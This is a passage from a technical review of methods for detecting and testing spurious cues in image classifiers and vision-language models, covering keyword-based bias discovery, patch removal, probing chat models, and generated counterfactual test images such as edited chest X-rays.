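| *From What to How* | CLIP and ImageNet networks | more robust than linear classifiers |
| CounterAnimal | CLIP network | larger drops than ImageNet networks of the same design |

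Three of these results fit a simple pattern, in which a network looks worse on cues that researchers found using a similar network. The noise test doesn't fit, because its masks came from an ImageNet network and CLIP still did badly. This may be because noise disturbs everything outside the object, while a low-spuriosity image only lacks a particular cue and has some other natural background. A network could classify otters on land accurately and still lose accuracy when noise covers the land. CLIP may also be unusually sensitive to noise, which the score only partly corrects for.

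Loggerhead turtles appear in both the noise test and CounterAnimal, and the results for this class depend heavily on which networks one compares. When Singla and colleagues added noise to a spurious background region, accuracy fell by 53.8 points for a CLIP ViT-B/32. That was more than the 30.8 points for a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet, but less than the 73.8 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. In CounterAnimal, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 was 21.6 points lower for turtles on the ground than for turtles in water. The gap was 55.0 points for the version trained on LAION-400M, which was used to select the photographs, and 42.6 for the one trained on LAION-2B.

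## Using language models and image tokens to find cues automatically

Labelling units and sorting photographs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have increasingly automated parts of it. Most of the newer methods collect images that a network gets wrong, or groups of similar images, and describe in words what the images have in common. They then score each description by how much better it fits those images than others. Some methods, but not all, finish by checking whether the cue changes the network's predictions.

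Much of this automation relies on CLIP, a model that turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image and a matching caption get similar embeddings, so software can measure how well the word "bamboo" fits a photograph that nobody has labelled.

### From errors to keywords

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits a statistical model that groups images by their embeddings, their labels and the network's predictions. One group might contain pictures of empty sky that the network classifies as "bird". To name a group, *Domino* averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then searches a fixed list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference.

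Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew the faulty group in advance, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs in which the class was correlated with something else, Domino ranked the right name for the group or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases. However, sorting the images by their true and predicted labels, a much simpler method, found these groups more accurately. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, because a network may still fail on groups that the tool misses.

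The Bias-to-Text method, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, describe, doesn't need a fixed list. A captioning program describes the images of a class that the network got wrong, and another program extracts common keywords. Each keyword gets a score:

score(keyword) = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images

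The similarities come from CLIP. For waterbirds in the Waterbirds data, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. (The formula can't give a value above 2, so the published scores are probably multiplied by 100.) Kim and colleagues also measured how well an image's similarity to "bamboo" predicted whether a waterbird was classified correctly. The AUC was 0.29, which means that a misclassified waterbird was more similar to "bamboo" than a correctly classified one in 71% of pairs. For "bird", the AUC was close to chance.

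Across all the keywords, the score and this AUC had a correlation of −0.95, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the score reflects how severe a bias is. But the two numbers were almost bound to be strongly correlated, because both compare the same CLIP similarities on the same two sets of images. Their training experiment is a better check. They used the keywords to sort the training images into groups and trained a network to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as with the true group labels (89.9%).

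The user still has to interpret a keyword. "Bamboo" names the background on which the network fails, and the user has to work out from it that the network relies on water. In ImageNet, "flower" appeared in captions of ants that CLIP had classified as bees, so the keyword named the cue itself. "Bee" came up for images of bees that were mislabelled "fly". "Cave" came up for wardrobes in poor households, where they often stood in dark rooms.

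The choice of captioning program mattered little for the strongest cues. Captions from all five programs that Kim and colleagues tried revealed "forest" and "bamboo" as cues for waterbirds, but captions from only one revealed "lake" for landbirds. Kim and colleagues also expect captions to be less informative for medical and satellite images. A caption may leave out the cue, and *ViG-Bias* (2024) tries to prevent this by using heat maps to focus the captioning program on the regions that influenced the classifier.

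### Searching without a classification task

Domino and Bias-to-Text need to know which answers are wrong. If a vision-language model such as CLIP ranks photographs for the query "good", there are no correct answers to compare with. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, instead compare the top results with the whole collection:

1. A captioning program describes every image, for example up to 2,000 photographs of faces.
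2. A language model extracts objects and descriptions of at most two words from each caption, such as "glasses" or "smiling".
3. A clustering program merges terms with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". Terms that appear fewer than ten times drop out.
4. The model under test ranks the images by how well they match a query, and the top k go into a separate set.
5. For each term e, the software computes a shift.

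shift(e) = share of the top k captions that contain e − share of all captions that contain e

Parent and colleagues generally report a term if its shift is at least 5 percentage points in either direction and the shift's 95% confidence interval, computed from 1,000 random resamplings of the images, excludes zero.

They applied this to five vision-language models and four image collections. With the query "good", AIMv2 ranked smiling faces higher. With the query "person", which every face matches, captions in AIMv2's top results mentioned an "Asian woman" 18.7 points more often than captions in the whole collection, an "Asian man" 16.9 points more often, and "smiling" 12.3 points more often. In one CLIP model's top results, captions mentioned "smiling" 8.7 points less often than in the whole collection.

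The captioning program may have biases of its own. Suppose it mentions a smile in a fraction α of the images that show one and in a fraction β of those that don't. The expected share of captions with "smiling" is then β + (α − β) · (true share). Subtracting the share for all images from the share for the top k cancels the first β:

expected shift = (α − β) · true shift

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points appears as 10. The shift gets smaller but keeps its direction as long as α is greater than β.

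This argument assumes that α and β are the same for the top images as for the rest. If 30% of faces smile in both sets, but the captioning program notices 80% of the smiles in the top images and 50% elsewhere, the captions will show a shift of about 9 points where there is none. The program could miss smiles unevenly like this if it and the model under test learned similar associations from the web. Small shifts are also statistically uncertain. Parent and colleagues derive an error bound that, for the top 100 of 2,000 images, guarantees the shift's direction with 95% probability only if the observed shift is above about 15 points.

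As one of several checks, they repeated the search for "person" on another collection of faces, using 15 term-model pairs that had shown a clear shift in the first collection. Fourteen shifted in the same direction, although some shifts almost vanished (for "shirt", from 6.1 points to 0.4). A biased captioning program could also produce the same error in both collections.

A test with a planted cue gave stronger evidence. The researchers turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then used a CLIP model to rank the whole set for "expensive". None of the top 20 was black and white, which would happen about once in a million times if the ranking ignored colour. SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the term with the largest bias. When the researchers removed the part of the query's embedding that corresponds to this term, black-and-white images appeared in the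 top results about as often as in the whole set, which confirms that the model had used the cue.

The Waterbirds check is weaker evidence, because SPELUNKA's extraction of "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the captions only means that the captions often mention backgrounds. In another test, a classifier used images' similarity to the 16 terms with the largest shifts to predict which images would be in the top 5%. Its average AUC over six queries was 0.93, against 0.79 for an adapted version of Domino. The terms therefore help to predict the ranking, but they need not be spurious. For example, a shift towards "ring" in a search for jewellery would be towards a core feature. Parent and colleagues say that the method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context.

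### Removing one patch at a time

Language-based methods are poor at finding a watermark if captions don't mention it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cues by their position in the image. A common vision transformer divides an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, researchers can delete a patch completely instead of painting over it or adding noise.

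Kang and colleagues remove the tokens one at a time. The influence of a token is the network's confidence in the correct class with all tokens, minus its confidence without that token. They then compare tokens inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

average index = average influence outside the box / average influence inside the box

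Suppose removing a watermark patch lowers the confidence by 6 points, and removing any of the other 99 patches outside the box has no effect. If removing a patch inside the box lowers it by 1 point on average and 2 at most, the maximum index is 3 and the average index is only 0.06. Kang and colleagues used high values of the maximum index to find watermarks in ImageNet.

They computed both indices for three transformers of the same design on 38,775 ImageNet validation images, after leaving out those in which the box covered nearly everything. On images that all three networks classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.68 for one trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and only 0.35 for the DINO network. The DINO transformers also did better than the average transformer in the noise test.

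Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images contain more spurious features. The maximum index supports this, since it was higher for all three networks on images that at least one of them misclassified. But the average index was lower on those images for two of the networks. Influence is also always measured for the correct class, so the indices don't show which patches of a misclassified image led to the wrong answer.

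The classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest maximum index for every network on correctly classified images. In several hundred images with high values, Kang and colleagues found explanations besides spurious features. Some boxes were misplaced, and some objects filled no more than one patch. A high value therefore means that something outside the box matters, but a person has to look at the image to find out what it is.

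Removing single patches can also miss a large cue. If the network relies on the lake to recognise a duck, removing one patch of water leaves the rest of the lake visible, and the network's confidence may hardly change. The method works better for watermarks because they cover only a few patches.

As a check, Kang and colleagues compared the indices with a noise test on 4,375 images from 20 Salient ImageNet classes. In 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the network and the index, the two methods agreed on whether the region outside the object mattered more than the object. Some of this agreement could be chance if one of the two answers was more common under both methods.

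In a medical case study, they trained three transformers to classify breast masses in mammograms and used the outline of the breast in place of the box. In some images, the influential patches lay outside the breast, for example on fat tissue of the chest. The study shows selected images but doesn't report how often this happened or test whether the patches caused wrong diagnoses. A misleading mark inside the breast but away from the mass would count as core, so a low index wouldn't show that the network had used the mass.

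### Asking chat models what they see

A language model can suggest cues for testing multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a feeder with a bird, and then to filter the list through further questions. An object detector scores each image for each remaining cue. For each cue, the researchers take the 50 or 100 highest-scoring images and as many of the lowest-scoring, and ask the chat model three versions of "Is there a bird in the image?". For each object, they report the cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers between the two groups.

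| Model | "Yes" with the object present (COCO), with cue / without | "Yes" with the object absent (100 ImageNet classes), with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% / 80.1% | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% / 86.4% | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% / 80.0% | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 18.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 5.2% / 0.2% |

COCO is a collection of everyday scenes. On the ImageNet classes, a cue made a false "yes" roughly 10 to 26 times as common. Reporting only the largest difference inflates these results. If a model were 90% accurate on every set of 100 images and none of 20 independent cues had any effect, the largest difference would still average about 8 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and report that the differences are statistically significant, but the differences in the COCO column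 are probably too large.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong and, when asked about these errors, attributed 1,717 to spurious cues. Human annotators accepted 194 of those attributions. The researchers then generated ten images with the cue and ten without it for each accepted case, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the cue. This test is loose because each set has only ten images. If each model were right 50% of the time, with or without the cue, about a third of cases would pass by chance.

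On the 124 original questions, 15 models from 2025 or earlier scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. They scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, because GPT-4o had got every original question wrong. On the generated images with the cue, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the best model 51.5%.

The two studies got different results when they warned models about spurious features. Yang and colleagues told models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, which raised a small Qwen model's score on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%. Hosseini and colleagues found no substantial benefit, even when they named the strongest cue. They asked only whether an object was present, while Yang and colleagues also asked about things like the weather or what someone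 was doing. A second look at the image may help more with those questions.

### Software compared with crowd workers

Software can cover more classes than the crowd workers, whose labels identified no spurious feature for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes. GPT-4 can suggest cues for any object, but a language model suggests things that usually accompany the object, so it would probably not suggest a hospital tag or a watermark. SpurLens also needs enough images both with and without the cue.

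SpurLens checked its object detector against human annotators, who agreed with it on whether a cue was visible in 92.5% of COCO images and 89.4% of ImageNet images. For 20 pairs of an object and a cue, the differences in "yes" answers based on the annotators' labels had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on the detector's, so the detector is reliable enough for this purpose. Blaming an error on a cue is much harder than detecting one. In SpuriVerse, people rejected 89% of the cases GPT-4o proposed.

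Every method that uses words has trouble with cues that have no name. SpurLens also excludes "sunlight" by design, because nobody can mark exactly which pixels show it. Captions can sometimes identify a cue better than a heat map can. For example, one of the terms SPELUNKA extracted was "blurry background", which names the blur itself. Removing tokens doesn't require a name, but like the crowd workers' task, it requires a cue with a location.

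| Method | Source of the candidate cues | Who or what decides that a cue is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | units of a robust network | majority of five crowd workers |
| Domino | fixed list of phrases | the user |
| Bias-to-Text | captions of misclassified images | the user |
| SPELUNKA | captions of all images | the user |
| Token removal | patches of the image | a box drawn by annotators, then the user |
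| SpurLens | GPT-4 | GPT-4's filter, then the difference in answers |
| SpuriVerse | GPT-4o's explanations of its errors | annotators, then a test on generated images |

SpurLens comes closest to replacing the crowd workers' vote. Its filter uses GPT-4 to judge whether the cue is part of the object. The workers answered nearly the same question, but GPT-4 gets only text, not images. People still set the standard for what counts as part of an object, because the researchers wrote example answers into the filter's instructions, such as that a collar is not part of a dog.

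## Constructing counterfactual test images

Once researchers have identified a cue, such as water behind a duck, they can test whether a classifier uses it by changing only that cue. Real photographs rarely allow this. In CounterAnimal, for example, backgrounds seem to explain only part of the drop in accuracy. A counterfactual image is an edited or generated version of a photograph in which only one factor is meant to change.

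In practice, the edit nearly always changes something else. A duck cut out of its photograph has a rough edge, and the hole it leaves behind shows how big it was. An image generator asked for a duck on a lawn may draw a different kind of duck. A fall in accuracy therefore has roughly two parts:

fall = effect of the changed factor + effect of everything else that the edit changed

A control set can account for most of the effect of editing on accuracy. Its images go through the same editing but keep the original value of the factor, such as ducks pasted onto a different stretch of water. The difference in accuracy between the control and the changed images then comes mostly from the factor.

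### Cutting and pasting

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the Backgrounds Challenge, a public collection of test images in which objects from ImageNet appear on other backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They traced the objects' outlines with an algorithm called GrabCut, then checked the test images by hand and removed those in which the outline was badly wrong or included much of the old background.

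They made seven altered versions of the images. The accuracies here are for a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs of the nine classes, for which guessing would give 11%:

| Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| pasted | from another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| pasted | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| pasted | from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
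| unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| black, in the shape of the object | unchanged | 55.8% |
| hidden by a black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |
| hidden by copies of the background | unchanged | 43.6% |

In the control images, each object is pasted onto a background from its own class. An insect pasted onto another insect's background has the same rough edges as one pasted onto a fish's background, but its surroundings still suggest the right class. Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as the accuracy on these control images minus the accuracy on images with random backgrounds, which is 14.3 points here. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have given 20.7 points, but that difference includes accuracy lost because of the pasting.

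The control matters even more for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on the control and 76.3% with random backgrounds, so it lost 13.9 points on the control and only 6.0 more with random backgrounds. Some of the 13.9-point loss may be due to the background, because the classes are so broad that a shark can be pasted onto a photograph of a trout stream. Li's later control avoids this problem by pasting each object back onto its own photograph.

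The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 for five trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class, and one insect background did this for 52% of the non-insect objects. These figures describe the worst case among many backgrounds, so they are a poorer guide than the gap to how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

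Removing the object from an image can leave information about it behind. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues tested a network on images with the object hidden. The network had trained only on objects against black, so it had never seen a background. It was right about 23% of the time, probably because the size of the hidden area gave a hint. An object's outline gives more information: the ResNet-50 in the table was 55.8% accurate when the object was replaced by a black shape with the same outline, compared with 34.0% for a black rectangle, although the rectangle also hides some of the background.

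After cutting objects out of images, Xiao and colleagues filled some of the holes with strips of the same background instead of using a neural network to fill them. Such a network may have learned that insects often sit on flowers, and could paint a new insect into the hole in a picture of a flower.

Like black patches, black backgrounds are unlike the images most classifiers were trained on. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a newer study of objects and backgrounds, uses three neutral backgrounds as controls: black, white and random noise dominated by coarse patterns. A result that holds on all three is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of black.

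### Teaching a generator what a class looks like

Pasted objects often have the wrong size, lighting or position for their surroundings. A text-to-image model can generate the whole scene instead, but its version of the object may differ from the dataset's. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain et al., 2023) gives the example of plates. In ImageNet, plates usually have food on them, whereas Stable Diffusion nearly always draws an empty plate when prompted with "plate". A test using generated images of plates on grass would then change both the background and whether the plate has food on it.

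Their solution relies on textual inversion, a method that gives the generator a new word for each class. A text-to-image model turns every word of a description into an embedding, so a new word needs only a new list of numbers, v. To find v for ImageNet's plates, one adds noise to training images of plates, describes each as "a photo of a S", where S is the new word, and adjusts v until the generator predicts the noise as well as it can:

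minimise over v: the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, "a photo of a S")‖²

Here ε and zₜ are the added noise and the noisy image, as before, and ε̂ is the generator's prediction of the noise. The average is over the images, the steps and random draws of the noise, and v affects the prediction through the description. This is the same loss that trained the generator, but the generator's weights stay fixed and only v changes. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 optimization steps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and called the result ImageNet*. They could then ask for "a photo of a S in the grass" and get plates with food.

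The new word can also pick up whatever usually surrounds the object. If most training images of a duck show water, the word for "duck" may encode some of the water, and the prompt "a S on a lawn" may produce a lawn with a pond. This is partly an advantage for Vendrow and colleagues, who want the generated images to match the data set in everything except the requested change, but it is a problem when the requested change is to remove those surroundings.

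### Plates in the grass

When Stable Diffusion drew plates in the grass from the plain word "plate", a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of them. With the new word, it recognised 90% of plates in general and 75% of plates in the grass. When Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet* to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. Most of the apparent failure on grass was therefore due to the missing food, which is a much stronger spurious feature of "plate" than the table is.

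They then photographed a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the network on the pictures. They present the results as confirming that the empty plate was the problem. This is the right kind of check because it changes the same factors in front of a camera. However, they show only a few photographs with the network's answer under each, which is not enough to tell whether the fall on real grass would also be about 15 points.

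An automatic filter removed generated images that lacked the object or the requested change. It used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to two captions, such as "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass". For the object, Vendrow and colleagues set the similarity threshold so that a fifth of ImageNet's validation images of the class would fail. For the change, they inspected images with different similarities and picked a threshold above which all the inspected images showed it. The filter kept 80.3% of the images for grass, 48.3% for rain and 29.9% for scenes with a person next to the object. It may have removed some good images that CLIP failed to recognise, which would make a classifier look less sensitive to the change than it is.

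Crowd workers checked samples of the images. Five workers saw each grid of 48 and marked the images that showed a given object or, in a separate task, a given change such as snow. They marked a larger share of the images from ImageNet* than of those from a Bing search, and filtering raised that share further.

The published test set covers 23 changes to backgrounds, weather, lighting, colour and style. Vendrow and colleagues measure each drop in accuracy against generated images of the same classes without the change. Because the generator's general flaws affect both sets, most of them cancel out. Networks that were more accurate on the unchanged images also tended to do better when the background changed, but this advantage was smaller when the lighting changed.

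### Four breeds of dog

In *Dataset Interfaces*, the generated images test networks that learned from photographs. For *Spawrious*, Stable Diffusion generated both the training and test images, 152,064 in all. They show four dog breeds in six places, and the prompts also vary the fur, pose and time of day. A captioning program described each image, and the researchers kept those whose captions contained certain keywords, of which they mention only "dog". Filtering on that word would remove an image of an empty beach but not one of a corgi that looks like a dachshund. They report no human check of the images.

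The dataset has six versions. In one of them, the training images link bulldogs with jungle, dachshunds with mountains, labradors with snow and corgis with desert. 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another follow this pattern, and the rest show dogs of every breed on a beach. In the test images, each breed appears only in a place that was linked to another breed in training. For example, all the bulldogs are on mountains and all the dachshunds are in snow.

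A ResNet-50 with standard training was right on 71.3% of these test images. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds as in training, all the methods the researchers tried reached 98% to 99%. Three of the other versions link two breeds with two places in training and then swap the places in the test. The largest fall in accuracy, to 53.1%, and the smallest, to 83.8%, both came among these three. The researchers chose the versions partly by how badly a standard classifier did on them, so the falls don't show how much a typical change of background would matter.

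Poorly drawn dogs are unlikely to be the main cause of the mistakes. If the two training sets are equally large, 8% of the images show dogs on a beach, where the background doesn't indicate the breed. A network that is right on 98% of all images must be right on at least three quarters of these, even if all its mistakes are on the beach, so it has learned to recognise the breeds. The mistakes also depend on the background. In the version with jungle and snow, the most common error was to label dachshunds in snow as labradors, and a general flaw in the generator would not produce that pattern. The generator may still draw some breeds less clearly in some places, and the researchers report no comparison with real photographs of the same breeds and backgrounds.

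### Keeping only the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images such as a backpack in a wheat field, pairing 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised the object in 95.8% of the generated images with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues tried the images on three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50, and kept only those that all four networks misclassified. The ViT-L/14 was one of the four, so at most 4.2% of the images with varied backgrounds could qualify.

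Graduate students then made a first pass to remove images that did not match their labels, and 679 crowd workers checked the result, with 91% agreement. The workers accepted an image if they could recognise the main object or if it could serve the same function as the labelled object. The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

On this set, a ResNet-101 was right 12.6% of the time, down from 67.7% on ImageNet. A ViT-L/16 fell from 68.7% to 9.3%. Zhang and colleagues also applied their selection to real photographs, keeping the ImageNet images that fooled the selecting networks:

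| Network | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that fooled the selecting networks | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

They conclude that generated images are about as good as real ones at revealing failures that networks share. But the real photographs have no new backgrounds, textures or materials, and accuracy on them fell even further. Some of these photographs probably have wrong labels, which would make the comparison less exact, but selection alone can still produce drops this large, so the low scores on ImageNet-D are poor evidence about the effect of backgrounds. CLIP's 95.8% accuracy on the unselected images is a better guide to that effect, although Stable Diffusion may draw objects more clearly than they appear in photographs.

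The two chat models had an easier task than the other networks because they only had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance.

Individual mistakes suggest that CLIP relies on the background. It labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". To find out how common such mistakes are, one could generate the same plungers in a bathroom and compare CLIP's mistakes on the two sets before selecting any images.

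### Traces of the generator

A generated image can also differ from a photograph in ways that people don't notice. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) isolates these differences by adding noise to real photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps the general content but introduces the generator's traces. Networks trained on the treated photographs did worse than networks trained on the originals, even when the treatment was slight. The same treatment could serve as a control for test images. If a classifier did equally well on ordinary photographs before and after treatment, the traces alone would not explain a drop in its accuracy on generated scenes.

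Automatic filters need testing too. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a test set where snow or a cartoon style gets gradually stronger, evaluates its filters against human labels. People marked generated images as showing the class, partly showing it or not showing it. The "partly" label is useful because heavy snow can hide so much of an object that people are unsure what it is, and a classifier's mistake on such an image doesn't show that it relied on a snow-free background. The images in each series start from the same random noise, which helps keep the rest of the scene similar.

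### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

Some cues affect the whole image, so they can't be cut out or described as a background. One example is the direction the rays travel in a chest X-ray. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, they enter through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, they enter from the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. If one view is more common among patients with an effusion (fluid around the lungs), a classifier can use the view to predict the effusion.

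Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, change the view with a causal model of how an X-ray comes about:

image = f(view, sex, age, effusion, u)

The function f is a generator, and u stands for everything that the other four factors leave out, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. Making a counterfactual image takes three steps:

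1. The generator runs backwards, from the X-ray and its recorded view, sex, age and effusion to a value of u.
2. The researchers replace the view, for example AP with PA, and keep the other three factors.
3. The generator runs forwards from the new values and the same u.

Their generator is a flow model, which is related to diffusion models. It learns a path between images and noise and can follow it in both directions. The researchers first trained it on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, then adapted it to a collection from the National Institutes of Health.

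In the causal graph for this test, arrows run from each of the four factors to the image. For a separate test, Xing and colleagues added arrows from age to effusion and from effusion to view, assuming that patients with severe effusions move less and are more often X-rayed lying down. Changing the effusion can then change the view, which happened in 307 of 1,500 cases. The extra arrows would not affect the view test, because none leads from the view to age or effusion.

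To test whether the edits reveal a shortcut, the researchers selected training and test images with ten strengths of the link between view and effusion. They tied effusion to the PA view, the opposite of the link in their graph. In the most biased training set, 81.0% of the PA images and 0.6% of the AP images showed an effusion. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, then flipped the view of every test image. The share of answers that changed rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on unedited test images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so a developer who checked only the AUC could have missed much of the problem.

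In further training runs, Xing and colleagues compared ways to reduce the reliance. One of them added X-rays with flipped views to the training data. These are the shares of answers that changed when the view changed:

| Training data | Weakest link | Intermediate link | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| With copies of rare combinations | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
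| With ordinary alterations, such as cropping | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| With flipped views | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

With the strongest link, adding flipped views lowered the rate from 0.593 to 0.115. This drop is much larger than the standard deviation of the rate without flipped views, which was 0.197 across the five training runs. The researchers used one version of their generator for the training images and another for the test images, so that a classifier wouldn't score better just by getting used to one generator's edits. The two versions are closely related, though, and may share some flaws.

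Evidence from real X-rays is weaker. The AUC on unedited images rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, as expected, because the test images contained the same link and a classifier that used it was often right. Xing and colleagues point out that an unbiased test set is not always available, but they could have built a more balanced one here. Even their least biased training set contained 294 AP images and 354 PA images with an effusion. On real images, flipped views reduced the difference in AUC between the two views from 0.084 to 0.071, while copying rare combinations reduced it to 0.030.

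### What changes along with the view

Xing and colleagues checked their edits with separately trained classifiers. After a change of view, these classifiers recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images, but their effusion predictions matched the original label in only 72.6%. The match rate was 82.7% after a change of age and 80.7% after a change of sex. The classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, but the lower match rate after a change of view suggests that changing the view sometimes adds or removes signs of an effusion. In those images, a classifier that changes its prediction may be correct.

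This leakage probably doesn't explain why the rate of changed answers rose with the strength of the link, since the generator made the same kind of edit each time, but it does make any single rate hard to interpret. As a control, the researchers also mirrored, shifted and recoloured the original X-rays, and the rate for these stayed flat, but these images never went through the generator. Running each X-ray through the generator without changing the view would have been a closer control.

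The causal model assumes that u is independent of the four factors and that no hidden cause affects both the factors and the image. Severe illness could be such a cause, because very ill patients are more likely to have both an AP view and tubes in their chest. If the model has no separate factor for tubes, changing the view to AP may also add tubes, and a classifier that responds to tubes will then appear to respond to the view.

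Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate the assumption about hidden causes, and that nobody can test it from images and labels alone. They found that, in the version of the generator that supplied the training images, a simple classifier could predict the view from u with an AUC of 0.967, where independence would give 0.5. They therefore describe their images as counterfactuals relative to the model they fitted. Such an image may not match the X-ray that a hospital would have taken of the same patient from the other side.

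### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

In a counterfactual test, the researcher chooses an edit to an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Counterfactual explanations reverse this procedure. The researcher chooses the prediction, and a program searches for a small, realistic edit that produces it.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, present a method of this kind called DiME. To explain why a network says that someone in a portrait is smiling, DiME adds a moderate amount of noise to the portrait and then removes it step by step. At each step, it estimates what the finished image would look like and steers the next step to reduce

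λ₁ · (loss for the answer "not smiling") + λ₂ · (visual difference from the original)

DiME applies the classifier to an estimate of the clean image because the classifier was trained only on clean images and might misclassify a noisy one. If the final image doesn't change the classifier's prediction, DiME increases λ₁ and tries again, up to a limit.

This search aims to change the classifier's answer, so a high rate of changed answers doesn't measure reliance on a cue, unlike in the X-ray test. Researchers instead look at what the edit changed. If the mouth changes, the classifier probably uses a core feature, whereas a change in hair or make-up would suggest a spurious one. But the generator learned from portraits in which such features occur together, and it may change the hair only because it is changing the mouth. *DeCoDEx* (2024), a related method for chest X-rays, tries to limit such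 side effects with a second network that detects artefacts such as medical devices and guides the edit so that the signs of disease change and the device stays. An explanation can still suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, which researchers can then check by changing that cue alone.

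## Editing training images to fill rare groups

Editing images can also change what a classifier learns. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land but only 56 of waterbirds on land. Replacing some of those landbirds with waterbirds, while keeping the land background, would fill the rare group. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), a 2025 method by Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, does this with Stable Diffusion. It starts from a ResNet-50 with standard training. Users don't have to know that the background is the cue, but they do have to name the object or feature that identifies the class, such as "bird" or "hair".

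### One landbird, step by step

Yazdan Parast and colleagues pick the images of each class with the lowest loss. They would probably pick a training image of a sparrow in front of bamboo, because the bird and the bamboo both make the classifier more confident that it is a landbird. Of the 1,300 landbirds they picked, only eight were on water, compared with about 65 in a random sample of that size. They picked practically all the waterbirds, including the 56 on land. Turning those 56 into landbirds only adds to the largest group, landbirds on land.

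Next, a program called LangSAM outlines whatever a short text names, in this case the bird. The outline gives a mask M, which is 1 on the sparrow and 0 everywhere else. Stable Diffusion then repaints only the masked part, a technique called inpainting. The noise goes only where the mask is 1:

zₜ = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε)

The formula returns the original image z₀ where M is 0 and is the ordinary diffusion formula where M is 1. A text prompt guides what the model generates in the region where M is 1.

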